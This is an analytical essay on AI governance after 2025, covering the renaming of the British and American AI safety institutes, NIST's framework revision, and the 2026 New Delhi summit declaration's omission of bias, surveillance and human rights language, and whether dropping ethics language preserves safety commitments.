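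In a statement to Parliament the same day, *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle described these as the priorities the team had "always focussed on". But the original remit was wider. In *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, published in November 2023, the UK government promised that the institute would explore "all the risks", including social harms. Kyle may still have been right about how the staff spent their time. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said it was "unclear if there's still a plan" to deal with bias and other harms if the institute would not.

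The American institute followed in June. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced that the institute would become a "pro-innovation, pro-science" Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Lutnick wanted it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). The word "demonstrable" could exclude some safety work as well as ethics, because loss of control is hard to demonstrate before it happens. The centre remains part of the standards agency NIST, which describes it as industry's main government contact for testing (NIST, 2025).

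In December 2025 the international network of these bodies also dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to "evolving priorities". The network's founding statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) had already called its members technical organisations, so it probably had less ethics work to lose than the British institute. All ten founding members stayed, including the United States and Kenya. They have since met in Seoul and issued guidance on testing, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*.

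The AI Action Plan requires NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk framework. In August 2026, a notice above NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) still described the revision as "in progress". The 2023 version lists fairness, with harmful bias managed, among the features of trustworthy AI, according to the summary in AGORA's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework*. The White House did not list bias or fairness among the deletions, so NIST could keep that passage and still comply, or it could treat fairness as part of diversity policy and cut it.

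### Money for work on bias

Kyle said his department would continue to deal with bias through its work on AI assurance and a grant programme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge. According to the UK government's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025), the programme provided just over £465,000 for four projects and ended in March 2025. Grant programmes normally end, so this doesn't show that ministers cut it, but a programme with about a month left was a poor answer to Birtwistle's question.

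All four projects found some bias. In one, researchers asked language models to rank nearly identical CVs with different names. One model tended to favour women and Black candidates for a job in human resources, but men and Asian candidates for a job in software. In another, a team at King's College London tested a model for predicting cardiac arrest in hospital patients. It was less accurate for people with short medical records, and women were under-represented in the data behind it.

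Britain still pays for research on such problems, and the change of name doesn't by itself show that total spending on ethics fell. Responsible AI UK, a publicly funded programme, has £35 million, about 75 times the value of the fairness grants. But a university team with a grant can't easily replace a government institute that tests new models before companies release them. The clearest loss in Britain is that the body with early access to the models no longer concentrates on bias.

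### Would safety researchers find the bias anyway?

Removing ethics from an institute's remit might matter little if safety researchers already studied bias and privacy. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) offers some support for this. It reviews 383 papers on AI safety, most of them peer-reviewed, from a search that closed on 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened, and sorts them by eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, and other papers covered privacy violations and breaches of ethical principles. Only some papers in the smallest group directly discussed human extinction.

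Safety and ethics can overlap, as they do in the case of the cardiac arrest model. A safety engineer would call its errors on unusual records a lack of robustness, and an ethicist would ask which patients the errors hurt, but both would want the same fix. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that safety should be a broad field, open to people who don't share a concern with existential risk.

Their review can't show how much AI safety and ethics research overlap, though, because they searched for variants of "safe", "robust" and "align" but not for "fairness" or "bias". Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched for keywords from both fields. Only 9.5 per cent of the 6,442 papers they examined, from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, used keywords from both. About 83 per cent of collaborations stayed within one community,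 and 5 per cent of the papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the links between the two.

The separation is less complete than those figures suggest, since about half of the researchers with two or more papers had used keywords from both fields. Keywords are also only a rough guide to a paper's subject. Still, the subjects seem to overlap more than the groups of people who study them. An institute that drops bias from its remit may keep staff who could measure it but have little reason to do so.

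### Where bias and surveillance went

Negotiators who leave a subject out of one text often assume that another text covers it. That assumption is worth checking for algorithmic bias and state surveillance. The New Delhi declaration contains neither the word "bias" nor the word "surveillance", although Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) describes the text as cautious about risks including surveillance. "Bias" had already disappeared from the main summit texts after Bletchley.

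| Text | Bias | State surveillance | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | No mention | No mention | Voluntary |
| Companies' New Delhi commitments, 2026 | Better testing across languages and cultures | No commitment | Voluntary |
| UNESCO Recommendation, 2021 | Fairness is a principle | Advice against mass surveillance | Not binding |
| Council of Europe AI convention, 2024 | Duty to respect equality | Duty to protect privacy, but not in national security work | Binding once in force |
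| EU AI Act, 2024 | Checks on the data behind high-risk systems | Limits on live facial recognition by police, but not on national security work | Binding in the EU |

The commitments cover bias better than they cover surveillance. The companies' promise in New Delhi is more specific than the single mention of bias at Bletchley, but it addresses only part of the problem, since a chatbot could work equally well in Hindi and English and still rank job applicants by race. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that companies also agreed to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems, partly to show the effects on jobs.

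The governments in New Delhi still addressed work by taking note of principles for retraining workers and a guide to workforce development. However, they treated job losses as a shortage of skills, and the declaration does not protect workers whom companies replace with AI.

Europe's rules on surveillance are firmer than those in any summit text, but they don't cover national security. Neither European text covers India, which hosted the 2026 summit. Amnesty International's *Global/India* (2026) objects that world leaders praised India's technology while ignoring police use of facial recognition and the expansion of surveillance. It also cites Amnesty's research on an automated system in the state of Telangana that excluded thousands of people from help with food, income and housing. None of the agreements in the table gives those people a binding remedy.

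Neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi text provides a remedy, so the words missing from New Delhi didn't cause that gap. The omission matters more for later declarations. If drafters reuse the New Delhi text as agreed language, anyone who wants a later declaration to mention surveillance will have to argue for adding it.

### Grounds for complaint

Nobody could have sued under any of the summit texts, so removing ethics language from them took away no legal claim. People have brought cases about AI under older law. In 2020 the Court of Appeal in London ruled for Ed Bridges, a Cardiff man who had challenged South Wales Police over live facial recognition. The judges found that officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where, which violated the right to privacy, and that the force had not properly checked whether the software was biased by race or sex. The judgment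 covered both subjects missing from the New Delhi text and did not rely on any AI agreement.

Complainants in India can also invoke a constitutional right to privacy. S. Q. Masood, an activist whom police had stopped and photographed in Hyderabad, relied on that right to challenge facial recognition, and in January 2022 the Telangana High Court asked the state to respond.

International law sets broader duties than are enforced in practice. The United States, China and India have all joined the UN convention against racial discrimination, so each must avoid it whether an official or an algorithm makes the decision. But none of the three allows individuals to complain to the committee that monitors the convention.

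A binding AI treaty could add a duty to tell people when a system made or shaped a decision, which general rights law often lacks. A family in Telangana that loses its food subsidy can hardly challenge an algorithm if it doesn't know one was used. The Council of Europe convention contains a roughly similar duty, so removing ethics language from a treaty would risk losing a legal protection, whereas removing it from a declaration mostly affects later negotiations.

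### What poorer states were offered

The New Delhi declaration is evidence that poorer states will still sign a text after "inclusive" is removed. India's Ministry of External Affairs now lists 92 endorsers, twelve of them African states, including Egypt and Mozambique. The text still covers affordable access to AI, but in different words. According to Brookings, the wider shift from safety to adoption happened because much of the world wants to use AI and fears being excluded from it. The list doesn't include governments' reasons for signing, however, and signing committed them to very little.

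Washington made these governments its own offer, in which the seller would set the terms. Kratsios announced programmes at several American agencies to help developing countries pay for American AI, and volunteers to help them install it. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, warn that poorer countries could end up renting large companies' models. They welcome the declaration's attention to access but criticise its silence on human rights and the lack of a way to track whether governments keep their voluntary promises.

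Other critics looked at who took part. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) credits the summit with a less Western agenda but reports criticism of corporate influence and the exclusion of civil society. Derechos Digitales (2026), a Latin American rights group, argues that governments left rights and justice to campaigners who had little space in the official programme. Poorer governments may have lost little when "inclusive" disappeared, but their citizens could lose more, because ministers who want cheap computing power have no particular reason to ask for limits on how their own ministries use it.

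### "Safety" as a pretext for censorship

American officials and human rights groups both fear that governments will use AI rules to control people. Kratsios told the New Delhi summit that "obsessions" such as climate and equity, pursued in the name of safety, increase the danger of "tyrannical control", but he gave no examples. Lutnick complained, in remarks quoted by CIO Dive, that officials had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". If he is right, replacing "safety" with "security" does not remove the risk, because governments can use either word to justify censorship.

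China's standard for generative AI counts some political speech as a safety risk. If a treaty required each party to "ensure AI safety" but left out free expression, Beijing could report censoring that speech as compliance.

Rights language has not prevented the practice, though. China accepted the term "human rights" at Bletchley in 2023 and in Paris in February 2025, and the standard took effect that November. The words would probably restrain a government more if it had independent courts or an opposition that could quote them. Soviet dissidents quoted the Helsinki Final Act even though they had no such courts.

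How much a text loses also depends on what remains. A censor can justify a great deal under a broad duty to keep AI "safe" or "secure", but very little under a duty to report AI systems that enter other people's computers. Drafters who want to remove rights language therefore have a reason to remove the broad words too and name specific dangers instead.

### Did the omission protect safety?

The New Delhi summit text lacked both ethics language and safety content, although supporters of decoupling argue that giving up the first at least saves the second. On the eve of the summit, Britain's deputy prime minister, David Lammy, spoke of "baking in robust and fair safety standards", according to Deccan Herald's *Delhi summit 'important moment' to unlock full benefits of AI* (2026). The draft that the Council of the European Union had circulated six days earlier contained neither "fair" nor "safety",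 and Britain endorsed the final version anyway.

Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute complained to Nolan that delegates had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors, but that none of these appeared in the official outcome. The computer scientist Stuart Russell was less critical, telling AFP that the commitments were "not completely inconsequential" and that he hoped governments would build binding ones on them.

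Omitting ethics language was not enough to keep safety in the New Delhi text, but that doesn't show that the omission weakened safety. In Paris, where France kept the ethics language, the participants also dropped the plan from Seoul for common thresholds on severe risk. Safety content shrank at both summits, which suggests another cause, perhaps the hosts' interest in investment or the US government's dislike of both ethics and safety language. Kratsios argued in the same speech that focusing on safety and "speculative risks" protects established companies from competition. Removing "equity" from a draft would not make an official who thinks this more willing to accept "safety".

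The institutes are a better case for decoupling. The British institute dropped its work on bias but continued working on weapons, cyberattacks and possible loss of control. The network kept its members and its testing after dropping the word "safety". These bodies had staff, methods and a definite task that could survive a change of vocabulary, whereas the New Delhi declaration had no comparable safety duty to preserve. Even so, nobody can say whether the institutes would have lost American support if they had kept a small team on bias.

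### A text that the leading powers reject

Defenders of decoupling have a strong reply to most of these worries. If the United States and China reject an agreement on the most capable models, it protects nobody from those models, including the people the ethics language was meant to help. The word "inclusive" in a treaty does not help a woman in Hyderabad if the treaty fails to stop an engineered pandemic. Governments also keep their human rights obligations when an AI text omits them. A state that joined the convention on racial discrimination remains bound by it, and the Vienna Convention requires interpreters of a new treaty to take account of other relevant rules between the parties. Repeating those duties in every AI text may add no protection and could lead an important state not to sign. States can also address these subjects in forums whose members want to deal with them, as they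 did with equality and privacy at the Council of Europe.

For a duty to report escaped models, I find no good answer to this in the critics' arguments.

The reply works less well for rules about how governments treat their own citizens. Twenty states that agree to tell people when an algorithm has refused them a benefit can protect those people without help from the United States or China.

Whether existing law protects someone also depends on where they live. Bridges had a court that could rule against the police, which people in many countries lack. Human rights treaties mainly bind states, so someone harmed by a private company's model must usually rely on national law.

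When ethics language is removed from an agreed text, it can also disappear from what the parties say about that text. The European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) praises innovation, partnership with India and stronger global governance of AI, but does not mention human rights. One press release is weak evidence, but the omission is notable because the EU is the party most likely to raise the subject.

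Treaty drafters have a partial remedy, a saving clause, which preserves obligations that the parties already have. An invented one might read:

> Nothing in this agreement reduces any party's obligations under human rights law or authorises a party to restrict lawful speech.

Washington might accept the first half of the clause, since the American delegate who opposed the UN's AI panel listed human rights among the UN's core missions, and it would probably welcome the second half. Beijing might accept both because it decides which speech is lawful in China. For the same reason, the clause would do little for Chinese citizens. A government couldn't cite the AI agreement as its authority for censorship, but it could still censor speech under its own laws.

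### Following the people affected

Researchers could settle the dispute over legal protection by studying people denied a benefit by an automated system in a country that joins the Council of Europe convention. They would sample cases from the two years before the convention took effect there and the two years after, and record how many people learned that a system was involved, how many received reasons and how many got the decision reversed. If the proportions barely changed, general rights law was already providing the protection and the AI text added little. They would also need to compare the results with a country that did not join, in case courts or technology had changed everywhere.

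The British and American institutes could answer the question about money by publishing staff time and budgets by subject for each year since 2023, including any work on bias that moved to another department. NIST's revised framework will be a simpler test, because readers can check whether it still includes the passage on fairness and harmful bias.

Researchers would need to know the order of the deletions to find out whether giving up ethics language protects safety language. If the early New Delhi drafts show that "human rights" was removed first and "safety" later, giving up the first term did little to protect the second. If one government asked for both deletions together, it objected to both subjects. If India never put "safety" in the draft, there was no trade between the two terms to evaluate.
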